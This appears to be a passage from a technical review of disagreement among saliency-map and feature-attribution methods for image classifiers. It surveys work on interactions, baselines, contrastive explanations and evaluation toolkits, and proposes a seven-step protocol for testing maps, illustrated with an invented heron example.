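Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, extend this result to groups of features, such as patches of pixels. They prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement among methods including Occlusion, SHAP, RISE, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

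According to Papernotes' unsigned summary of *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, occlusion gives each patch the whole of every interaction it takes part in, while SHAP divides each interaction equally among its patches. LIME and RISE follow a rule like the Banzhaf value, another way of dividing a payoff in game theory. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each patch half of a two-patch interaction, but for three patches the Shapley value gives each a third and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter.

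Laberge and Ahmad also prove that interactions make faithfulness metrics disagree. The three-patch model shows how. Each row of this table is a possible metric, and each entry is the sum of the squared errors when someone uses a map's scores to predict the model's behaviour:

| What the scores have to predict | Removal map | Addition map | Shapley map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drop from hiding each single patch | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
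| The rise from showing each single patch | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The model's score for all eight combinations of visible patches | 6 | 2 | 1 |

For example, the addition map predicts that hiding either A or B alone lowers the score by 1 point. Neither does, so the map's error in the first row is 1² + 1² = 2. Each map has the lower error on one of the tests, so if a benchmark used only one test, the winner would depend on which test it used. Deletion and insertion can favour different maps for the same reason.

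### Merging the patches that interact

If we treat A and B as one group, removing both from the full image lowers the score from 1.3 to 0.3, and adding both to a blank image raises it from 0 to 1. The group therefore scores 1 and C scores 0.3 under all three definitions. If the tests also hide and show whole groups, every error in the table becomes zero. Laberge and Ahmad prove that, in general, when groups do not interact, a single explanation is optimal on all the faithfulness metrics they consider.

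Their algorithm, AGREED, searches for such groups. According to Papernotes, it works on one image and one baseline at a time:

1. Divide the image into small square patches.
2. For each patch, compute the squared difference between its removal score and its addition score.
3. Take the patch with the largest difference and merge it with the adjacent patch that interacts with it most strongly.
4. Repeat with the new groups until the total difference is small enough or a chosen number of groups remains.

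In the example, A and B each have a difference of 1 and C has a difference of 0. If A and B are neighbours, one merge removes all the disagreement. But if A is a dog's head and B is its tail, AGREED can't merge them directly because it joins only adjacent patches. It would first have to absorb the patches between them, whether or not the model uses those patches.

Laberge and Ahmad tested AGREED on MiniImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, with a VGG-16, a ResNet-18 and a ConvNeXt. According to Papernotes, AGREED's groups produced less disagreement between methods and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or ordinary superpixels with the same average patch size. Matching the size is important because larger groups automatically reduce disagreement, and a single group covering the whole image eliminates it.

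Part of this success is built in, since AGREED directly minimises the difference between two of the methods. Better evidence for the theory comes from methods that the algorithm doesn't use. On a table of marketing data, other pairs of methods also agreed more closely as the groups grew. Agreement improved more for models with mostly two-way interactions than for models with more complex ones.

Grouping also discards information. In their conference slides, Laberge and Ahmad ask how to interpret a group's contribution. The pair A and B scores 1 as a group whether either patch alone is enough or both are needed, so the difference visible in single-patch removal scores is lost in the grouped map. It would be useful to also report the interaction inside each group (−1 if either patch alone is enough and +1 if both are needed).

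### Baselines and dependent features

These results about interactions compare methods that hide features in the same way. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright argue that disagreement comes mainly from the choice of baseline. In one of their examples, the quantity to predict is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

and $X_2$ has an average of 2. For a case in which $X_2$ is exactly 2, a perfect model would give this feature three different scores:

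- The gradient is 1, because raising $X_2$ by a small amount raises the output by the same amount.
- Integrated Gradients gives 2 with a baseline of zero.
- Integrated Gradients gives 0 with the average as the baseline, because this case doesn't differ from the average.

They then trained networks on simulated data and measured how closely each feature's scores followed its true effect across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients with an average baseline and fast approximations of Shapley values both did well. These methods therefore mostly agreed on how a feature's effect varied from case to case, even when they ranked the features of a single case differently. Plain gradients did badly on this test. But in another simulation, in which only 10 of 20 features had any effect, they identified those 10 almost perfectly when the effects were linear.

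Koenen and Wright attribute disagreement among saliency maps to baselines, while Laberge and Ahmad attribute it to interactions. Their set-ups explain much of this difference. Koenen and Wright's simulated data had no interactions, so interactions in the data could not cause disagreement. AGREED uses one fixed baseline for each image, so differences between baselines could not cause disagreement there. Neither study shows which cause matters more when people compare ordinary saliency maps, which often differ in both respects.

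Another cause is dependence between features. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate it with the model $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, in which $X_3$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $X_4$ varies around $X_3$ with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $X_4$ is 1 and the other features are hidden. A method can fill in $X_3$ in two ways:

- It can draw values of $X_3$ without regard to $X_4$. They average zero, and $X_4$ gets a score of 2.
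- It can draw values that are likely given $X_4$. They average $\tanh(1)$, or about 0.76, and $X_4$ gets a score of 2.76.

The two scores differ even though $X_3$ and $X_4$ don't interact in the model.

Regions of a photograph depend strongly on each other, so the way a method fills a hidden region can strongly affect its result. If a model adds 1 point for each ear of a dog, covering one ear with grey lowers the score by 1. If software instead paints in whatever probably belongs there, it may restore the ear and leave the score unchanged. Putting both ears in one group might not help, because the software could restore both from the rest of the head.

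Herbinger and colleagues reduce disagreement by dividing the data into regions where interactions and dependence between features are weak. Among cases with $X_2 = 1$, for example, the term $3X_1X_2$ becomes $3X_1$, so the interaction disappears. Among cases with $X_3 = 1$, the dependence between $X_3$ and $X_4$ disappears. This method suits tables, whose columns have a fixed meaning. It would be harder to apply to photographs, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel doesn't select a meaningful set of images.

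They also define disagreement as a difference caused by how methods handle interactions or hide features, so their framework can't show that these are the only causes in practice. It excludes other causes, such as random sampling error and maps that explain different outputs.

### Disagreement about a linear model

Researchers disagree about the right answer even for a linear model, which has no interactions. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model whenever it is as simple as the explanation, so a linear model's explanation should be its weights. Koenen and Wright instead consider a method ideal if each feature's score is proportional to its weight times its value.

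Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. The first pixel ranks higher by weight (3 against 1) but lower by contribution, which is weight times value (0.3 against 0.9). If a feature can only be present (1) or absent (0), its contribution when present equals its weight, so this conflict affects pixel brightness more than patches that are either shown or hidden.

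Further tests of the model cannot show which definition is better, because that depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of a small change to the pixel or the pixel's share of the current score.

The framework of Han and colleagues, in which each method fits a simple model to the network on some set of altered images, also helps explain the three-patch example. The removal map describes the network near the full image and the addition map describes it near the blank one, so they differ in the way a curve's slope differs between two points. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this framework, so it doesn't give a similar interpretation of their scores.

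### What a correct map can fail to show

A map can be correct by its own definition and still not help with the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each.

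A model with one input shows why. The baseline is 0, the input is 0.5, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- The output of the first model rises steadily, with a slope of 2.
- The output of the second model rises to 1.5 at an input of 0.25 and then falls, with a slope of −2.

Because there is only one input, completeness forces its score to be 1 for both models. A user can't tell from this score whether a slightly larger input would raise the output. If the user guesses "yes" with probability $p$ after seeing a score of 1, the guess is right with probability $p$ for the first model and $1-p$ for the second. Whatever the value of $p$, the guess is no better than a coin toss for at least one of the models. With many inputs, linearity lets us make a similar argument about each input separately.

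The theorem has several limits:

- It concerns the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't establish that the methods fail on every trained network. In the image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, however, the results were also close to random guessing.
- It needs a class rich enough to contain models that match at the image and the baseline but behave differently near the image. If the user knew that the output could only rise with the input, the second model would be impossible and the score would be informative.
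- It doesn't cover methods that aren't complete. The vanilla gradient is 2 for the first model and −2 for the second, so it answers this particular question correctly. It would not reveal the effect of a large change.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the theorem as proof that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. That claim goes beyond the theorem, which concerns what a user can infer from a single method's scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP could agree perfectly and a user still couldn't answer the question about the slope from their scores, as in the one-input example.

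*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures how much an explanation adds to what the user already knows, starting from all the models consistent with the prediction the user has seen. With weak assumptions or none, common explanations are uninformative. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that only simple models have useful explanations of this kind for every input. If so, saliency maps are least reliable for the complex networks that people most want to explain.

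Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a slightly brighter pixel would raise the score, a researcher can brighten it and run the network again. This takes a lot of compute if the question concerns thousands of pixels or all their combinations, but little if the researcher is checking one claim that a map appears to support.

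### Why this class, and why this class instead of another

Two maps can also differ because they explain different outputs. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) draw two distinctions among the questions a map might answer. A question can be pointwise ("why husky?") or contrastive ("why husky and not Shih Tzu?"), and it can concern a single class or a group of classes ("why dog?").

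Suppose a dog's face adds 1 point to the husky score and its fur adds 2. For Shih Tzu, the face adds 0.2 points and the fur adds 2. The fur is the main reason for the high husky score. But it raises both scores equally, so it gives no reason to prefer husky to Shih Tzu:

| Question | Face | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 1 | 2 |
| Why husky and not Shih Tzu? | 0.8 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. The example has no interactions, so removal, addition and Shapley scores are the same within each row, and grouping the patches wouldn't make the two rows agree.

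This difference can arise even when two researchers both think they are asking "why husky?". If husky and Shih Tzu are the only classes, softmax gives the husky probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{Shih Tzu}})}}$$

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. A map of the probability therefore answers the contrastive question, while a map of the husky score answers the pointwise one. With more classes, the probability compares the husky score with all the others. Grad-CAM normally explains the score and RISE explains the probability, so some of their disagreement may come from this choice.

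Elisha and colleagues propose four metrics for such questions. All four cover a map's highest-scoring pixels with black, from 10 to 90 per cent of the image, and summarise the changes in probability as an area under a curve. For a map that explains why the model prefers class $B$ to class $A$, the metric is

$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image with the top share $\alpha$ of pixels covered and $f$ is the probability. The value is high if covering those pixels eliminates or reverses the lead of $B$. The other three metrics deal with one class against the rest of its group (CGC), a whole group (PGS), and one group against another (CGS).

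They compared methods on four networks and three photo datasets. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers, had the best CCS at 25.1. Grad-CAM followed with 22.6, Score-CAM with 22.1, SHAP with 15.9 and Integrated Gradients with 13.5. These five methods ranked in the same order on the other three metrics.

The identical rankings only weakly support having four metrics. The main comparison also scores each map only on the question it was made to answer. For example, it uses a contrastive version of Grad-CAM for CCS, the contrastive metric. Scoring an ordinary "why husky?" map on CCS would show whether the metric can detect a map that answers the wrong question.

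Elisha and colleagues also find higher values for PGS and CGS than for the other two metrics, and suggest that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This doesn't follow, because the metrics have different ranges. PGS averages the drop in probability over the classes in a group, and each group is supposed to contain at least five. Since probabilities add up to one, this average can't exceed 0.2, or 20 per cent. The reported values are around 46 for IIA, so they must be on another scale or come from a different calculation.

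Three of the four researchers also helped to develop IIA. When it came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, they took this as a sign that CDROP was flawed. CDROP may well be flawed, but ranking the expected winner lower isn't enough reason to reject a metric. The husky example is enough to establish the distinction between pointwise and contrastive questions without any of these results.

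### How to tell whether a disagreement is real

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a map. It describes attribution methods by five choices: the meaning of a missing feature, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, the set of altered images, and the rule for passing a score back through the network. Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually badly posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions the user prefers.

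This is true of the removal, addition and Shapley maps, but it doesn't apply to two maps that share all their assumptions. If these maps give different values, at least one of them must be wrong. The checklist is a guide to reporting, but the information it asks for also makes it possible to test whether two maps contradict each other:

1. **Output and unit.** Both maps must explain the same model, image and output, and score the same patches or pixels. A class score and a probability are different outputs.
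2. **Baseline.** Both methods must replace hidden parts in the same way.
3. **Definition of importance.** Both maps must measure the same quantity, such as the removal effect or the Shapley value.
4. **Approximation error.** The difference between the maps must be larger than the error in computing them.

The maps contradict each other only if they pass all four steps. These are the results for some pairs of maps from the examples above:

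| Pair of maps | Where they first differ | Do they contradict each other? |
|---|---|---|
| "Husky" and "husky, not Shih Tzu" | Output | No |
| Removal effect of an ear, with grey fill and with a painted-in ear | Baseline | No |
| Removal map and addition map of the three patches | Definition of importance | No |
| Two estimated Shapley maps that give A 0.60 and 0.40 | Possibly only approximation error | Not yet known |
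| Two removal maps that give A 0 and 1, with the same fill | Nowhere | Yes |

The fourth pair shows why the last step matters. Suppose each map averages A's effect over 25 random orders of the patches. A earns the point in about half of the orders, so the standard error of its score is $0.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.10$. The standard error of the difference between two such maps is about 0.14, so a difference of 0.20 could easily be due to chance, even though it changes the top patch from A in one map to B in the other. If each map used 2,500 orders, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.014, and a difference of 0.20 would point to a mistake or an undisclosed difference in the settings.

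Checking that the scores add up correctly would not detect this sampling error. A has 0.60 and B has 0.40 in one map, these scores are reversed in the other, and C has 0.30 in both, so each map adds up to 1.3. Repeating the calculation with new random seeds reveals the error. For methods that fit a model to masked images, researchers can also set some masks aside and test the fit on them. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME don't do this, so LIME may overfit the masks it drew.

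Once the four steps have established a contradiction, researchers can often resolve it by running the network. Covering A and running the network once shows which of the two removal maps is wrong. Computing exact Shapley values for three patches takes only eight runs, one for each combination of patches. With 20 superpixels there are about a million combinations, so researchers usually have to rely on better estimates.

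The test is harder to apply to Grad-CAM, because its formula doesn't correspond to a stated effect of changing the image. Suppose Grad-CAM highlights a dog's face and Occlusion gives the face a value of zero. The maps contradict each other only if the user takes the Grad-CAM highlight to mean that covering the face would lower the model's score. The user can check that reading by covering the face. If the model's score doesn't fall, the reading is wrong for this image, even if the software computed the Grad-CAM map correctly.

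## What a standard evaluation would have to specify

Researchers already have software for most of the tests that a saliency map needs, but they have not agreed on the settings, the order of the tests or the scores that count as a failure. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026). Of the 34, 44 per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24 per cent had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of data, also names inconsistent evaluation as a barrier to standard metrics.

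### What existing tools can support

Quantus is a Python toolkit for scoring explanations, mainly of image classifiers. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) introduced it with 27 metrics, when the three other libraries they examined had one or two each. Version 0.6.0 lists 37, including weight randomisation, ROAD and a test on mosaics.

These tests could show that a map is baseless. The toolkit accepts any array of scores as a map, so a user can run an edge detector's output through the same tests as a control. But the user has to think of this control, and the toolkit sets no pass marks. None of the 37 metrics compares two methods' maps with each other. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on a metric's settings. Their example deletion test uses a black fill and absolute scores, and either choice can change a ranking.

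The OpenXAI benchmark (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) includes a random explanation as a control. It compares each explanation with a reference answer, using the six agreement metrics of Krishna and colleagues. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues promised image and text datasets in their original abstract, but a later version of the paper still covers only tabular data.

Its results show how much a benchmark depends on its definition of importance. These scores are for a logistic regression on credit data:

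| Method | Feature agreement with the reference | Change in prediction when the top features change |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.039 |

SHAP scores almost as badly as random numbers, but this doesn't show that its explanations are baseless. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so the perfect scores suggest that the reference answer is the weights. SHAP measures contributions, which also depend on the feature's value. The second column probably favours gradients for the same reason, since a small change to a feature has the largest effect where the weight is largest.

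*Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard summary, or card, for each attribution method. Each card describes ten attributes, such as whether the method gives the same map every time and whether its maps respond to changes in the model. A hospital can learn from a card that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would ignore black pixels, which may mark a fracture on an X-ray. But the card summarises published tests of the method, so the hospital can't use it to judge a particular map from its own network.

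*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest catalogue, VXAI, which sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups mainly measure faithfulness. Few of the metrics have clear thresholds, and the catalogue does not test how well they work. It builds on earlier lists of desirable properties, such as the Co-12 properties (Nauta and colleagues, 2023), which include correctness, continuity (similar inputs should get similar explanations) and compactness.

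One group in the VXAI catalogue, which comes from the German research centre DFKI, covers comparisons between methods. Its online entry lists 19 works. Some treat one method as the reference, and others take agreement as a sign of reliability. The entry cites a warning that this can spread biases the methods share, but it gives no rule for deciding when two explanations contradict each other.

| Tool | Baseless | Ambiguous | Contradictory | Main gap |
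|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Yes, if the user adds control maps | Partly, through stability tests | No | Fixed settings and pass marks |
| OpenXAI | For tables, with a random control | Partly, through stability tests | Has agreement formulas, but uses them only against a reference | Images |
| Co-12 properties | Name the goal | Name the goal | No | A procedure |
| Saliency cards | For a method in general | Record whether reruns differ | Record settings that may differ | Results for the user's network |
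| VXAI catalogue | Lists tests | Lists stability tests | Lists ways to compare maps | Thresholds and evidence that the metrics work |

Official documents are more general. The US standards agency NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. One is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, which amounts to faithfulness, but NIST sets no threshold for meeting it. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification, covers objectives and approaches for explainability. IEEE 2894 is a guide, so it offers options rather than requirements. Anyone applying NIST's principle to a saliency map would still have to choose a statistic, a baseline and a control.

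### A candidate protocol

The protocol proposed below combines tests that researchers have tried separately. No one has tested the combination, and its numerical limits are conventions.

| Step | Input | Statistic | Decision rule | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the question | Model, image and class | None | Treat maps as rival answers only if their output, unit, baseline and definition of importance match | These four choices, and the treatment of signs and ties |
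| 2. Test dependence on the model | Maps from the trained network and from five copies with random weights | Rank correlation by region, with signs if available | Above 0.5 is a failure, if the new weights changed the output and an image of two unrelated objects gives the same result | Each correlation, and the change in output |
| 3. Test the effect on the prediction | The map, control maps, and 1,000 random maskings with each of two fills | Correlation between predicted and actual drops | Pass if the map beats 95% of its shuffled copies and every other control, with both fills | Correlations for the map and each control |
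| 4. Validate the method | The same method and settings on a benchmark with a known answer | Error against the known answer | A failure counts if its cause can also occur in the user's network | The benchmark, the method's score and a control's score |
| 5. Measure variation | 20 reruns, 10 slightly altered images and a search for sufficient regions | Standard deviation of each region's score, and the number of separate regions that each keep 90% of the output | Ambiguous if two or more separate regions are enough with both fills | Each kind of variation separately, and every region found |
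| 6. Compare maps | Two maps in the same unit | Overlap of the top regions, corrected for chance | Agreement if the overlap beats 95% of pairings with maps of other images | The overlap, the number of regions selected and the total |
| 7. Check for a contradiction | Two maps that match in step 1 | Difference divided by its standard error | Above 3, at least one map is wrong; run the network to find out which | The disputed claim and the result |

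Researchers should choose the limits before they see any maps. Otherwise they could pick the fill or the number of top regions that favours their preferred method.

Step 2 can reject a map but can't rank the maps that pass, so step 3 has to do the rest. If the map gives region $i$ a score of $\phi_i$, its predicted drop for a set of hidden regions $S$ is the sum of their scores, and the statistic is the correlation over many sets:

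$$r = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\ \ S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

A standard evaluation would need to compare each saliency map with controls, namely copies of the map with its scores shuffled among the regions, an edge detector's output, a spot in the centre of the image, and the same method's map from an untrained network. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones even when a metric has no accepted threshold.

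The way researchers alter the image must also match the definition of importance from step 1. They should hide one region at a time for a removal map, hide regions in many combinations for Shapley values, and make small changes to pixel values for a vanilla gradient. For Grad-CAM, they can only check the usual interpretation, that covering the highlighted area lowers the score.

In step 5, variation between reruns should not count as ambiguity, because it comes from the method and not from the network.

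To judge a method, researchers would repeat the protocol on at least 100 images and report the share of maps that pass. About 5 per cent of worthless maps would beat 95 per cent of their shuffled copies by chance, so a pass on one image is weak evidence about the method.

### An invented case with three maps

Suppose a network scores photographs for the class "heron", and one photograph is divided into 12 regions. Its score is 2 if the head or the wing (or both) is visible, plus 0.2 if the reeds are visible. The other nine regions have no effect, so the full image scores 2.2.

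Map 1 comes from guided backpropagation. Maps 2 and 3 come from two programs that both estimate Shapley values by averaging over 400 random orders, using the same regions and grey fill.

| Region | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reeds | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fence | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

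**Step 1.** Maps 2 and 3 match in all four respects, so they are competing answers to the same question. Map 1 has no stated definition of importance, so the later steps test only the usual interpretation of its highlights.

**Step 2.** Map 1 has a correlation of 0.90 with the maps from random networks, and the result is the same on a photograph of two unrelated objects, so it fails. Maps 2 and 3 have correlations below 0.10 and pass.

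**Step 3.** With 12 regions, the researchers can run the network on all 4,096 combinations instead of a sample. The results are the same with grey and with blur:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with actual drops | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Shuffled copies that do at least as well | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Map 1 scores slightly higher than its shuffled copies because the heron has strong outlines. But it does no better than the edge detector, which picks out the same five regions without using the model. Maps 2 and 3 score higher than every control. Even map 2 scores below 1, because the head and the wing interact and no set of separate scores can predict every drop.

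In step 4, the researchers test the methods on a grid of photographs, some of which have no connection to the output. All three methods give the unconnected photographs a score of zero. This rules out one error but doesn't help to choose between the maps.

**Step 5.** The head alone and the wing alone each keep 2 of the 2.2 points, or 91 per cent, so the explanation is ambiguous, which map 2 alone can't show.

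**Step 6.** Maps 2 and 3 have the same top three regions, so their overlap is 1, both before and after correction for chance. Map 1 has five regions tied for the top three places. If they share those places equally, map 1's expected overlap with map 2 is 0.60. The chance level is 3/12, so the corrected overlap is (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47. Someone judging the maps by agreement alone would therefore have missed the error in map 3 and thought map 1 was partly right.

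**Step 7.** Maps 2 and 3 differ by 0.5 on the head. Their standard errors are about 0.05 and 0.04, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.07. The difference is more than seven times its standard error, so the maps contradict each other. The 4,096 runs from step 3 are enough to calculate the head's exact Shapley value, which is 1.0, so map 3 is wrong.

The cause is a fault in the second program, which puts the head before the wing in three quarters of its orders instead of half. Reruns can't reveal this because they repeat the same bias. Running the program in step 4 on a hand-built model where either of two patches is enough would have exposed the fault earlier.

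Map 1 is baseless for this network and photograph, map 2 is correct but ambiguous, and map 3 is wrong and contradicts map 2. A useful report would show map 2 together with the two sufficient regions.

This case also shows why the maskings in step 3 must match the definition of importance. Hiding either the head or the wing alone changes nothing, so a correct removal map gives both of them zero, and it gives the reeds 0.2. The map's correlation with the actual drops is 1 when the test hides one region at a time, but only 0.11 over all 4,096 combinations.

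### Thresholds, cost and gaming

Small changes to the limits would change some of these results. If a sufficient region had to keep 95 per cent of the output, neither the head nor the wing would qualify alone, and the explanation would no longer count as ambiguous. The limit for step 2 is just as debatable. Gevaert and colleagues count a correlation above 0.2 as a failure, so the LRP maps that kept a correlation of 0.454 on a fully randomised vision transformer would fail their test but pass this one.

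The best argument for fixed limits is that they stop researchers from choosing a limit after seeing the results. Statisticians accept the 5 per cent significance level for similar reasons, although the figure is arbitrary. Reports should still give the scores so that readers can apply a different limit.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the attribution method. Step 3 requires 2,000 runs of the network per image, and the results can be reused for every map with the same regions and fills. Steps 2 and 5 require 35 extra maps per image from each method. Grad-CAM can produce those with 35 backward passes, but RISE with 4,000 masks per map requires 140,000 runs per image, or 140 million for 1,000 images.

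To reduce the work, an evaluation could run steps 2 and 5 on 50 images and step 3 on all of them. This would save little if the user needed a result for a particular scan, because the variation measured on other images may not apply to it.

Researchers could also optimise their methods for the protocol. Dembinsky and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A method could fit its scores to the maskings in step 3, much as LIME and KernelSHAP fit theirs to masked images. This is arguably a success if the map also predicts the effects of new maskings, since that is what the protocol tests. But the method could still exploit the way the network reacts to grey patches. Keeping some maskings and one fill hidden from its developers would make this harder.

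Selective reporting may be a bigger problem. Suppose a worthless map had a 5 per cent chance of passing each of the 37 metrics in Quantus. If the results were independent, it would have an 85 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but Quantus counts every combination of settings as a separate metric, so researchers get many more chances. A fixed protocol limits selective reporting if researchers publish the steps their method fails.

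### Whether evaluation should depend on the task

Boggust and colleagues object to tests that every method must pass. A saliency map is an abstraction, so it has to leave something out, and what it can safely leave out depends on the user. They interviewed nine people and found conflicting needs. A computational biologist wanted maps with few highlighted features, because colleagues had to check long protein sequences by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature, to spot cues that a model should not be using. A radiologist wanted a method that gives the same map every time, while a consultant did not think this mattered.

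The interviews also suggest where a common standard might be possible. Six of the eight people who discussed all ten attributes called sensitivity to the model essential. Only two of the nine called it essential to highlight few features, and four called this unimportant. Users may therefore agree more about whether a map should depend on the model than about how it should look.

However, this is weak support for a universal core. The six were all machine-learning researchers or developers of saliency methods. The consultant called model sensitivity nice to have, and the biologist called it unimportant. The biologist also doubted the usual test, because randomising a redundant layer may not change the model meaningfully. Step 2 addresses this by requiring the output to change.

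Moshkovitz and colleagues also reject a single universal benchmark. They want researchers to test whether an explanation helps particular people with a particular task, such as finding faults in a model. A faithful map can still be useless if, for example, it correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found but doesn't help the radiologist decide what to do next. None of the seven steps would detect this problem.

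They do consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, so an evaluation can include both kinds of test. The protocol checks whether a map describes the network accurately, and a user study can then check whether that description helps people. A user study alone would be risky, because a map can help people without being faithful. Some tasks may not need the faithfulness check, though. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

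### Whether definitions must come first

The same paper argues that the field has developed methods before settling what they should achieve. It used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences. About 77 per cent proposed a new method, and 11 per cent formally defined an objective. The language model's answers matched human answers in 88 per cent of the 25 cases checked by hand. On this view, a protocol could seem more precise than it is, because researchers would be measuring something they had not defined.

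The best support for this argument comes from a disagreement about *suppressors*, features that carry no information about the answer by themselves but help a model cancel out noise in other features. Suppose patch A of an X-ray shows a lesion signal of 1 plus an exposure level of 3, and patch B shows only the exposure level. A model that computes A − B gets 4 − 3 = 1, the lesion signal. If a researcher replaces B with an average exposure of 2, the output rises to 4 − 2 = 2.

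The model uses B, so a map that highlights B is faithful and would do well in step 3. But B contains no sign of a lesion. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanations against known answers, counts importance assigned to suppressors like B as a false positive. It criticises Quantus and OpenXAI because their faithfulness and robustness metrics can reward maps that assign such importance. More testing can't settle this dispute, because both sides could agree on every output of the model.

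Step 1 requires researchers to state whether a map should show what the model uses or what is associated with the disease, and only the first question leads to step 3. This is enough to test a particular claim, but it doesn't settle which question the field should adopt as standard.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the opposite view, that shared foundations could emerge from developing methods, as they did in deep learning. They reply that predictions gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, which explainability lacks. In the personal essay *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, one of them, Srinivas (2026), hopes that the field will eventually agree on a challenge comparable to ImageNet. A trial protocol could help researchers find such a challenge by showing which definitions lead to repeatable results, as long as they remain willing to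 change the protocol's first step.
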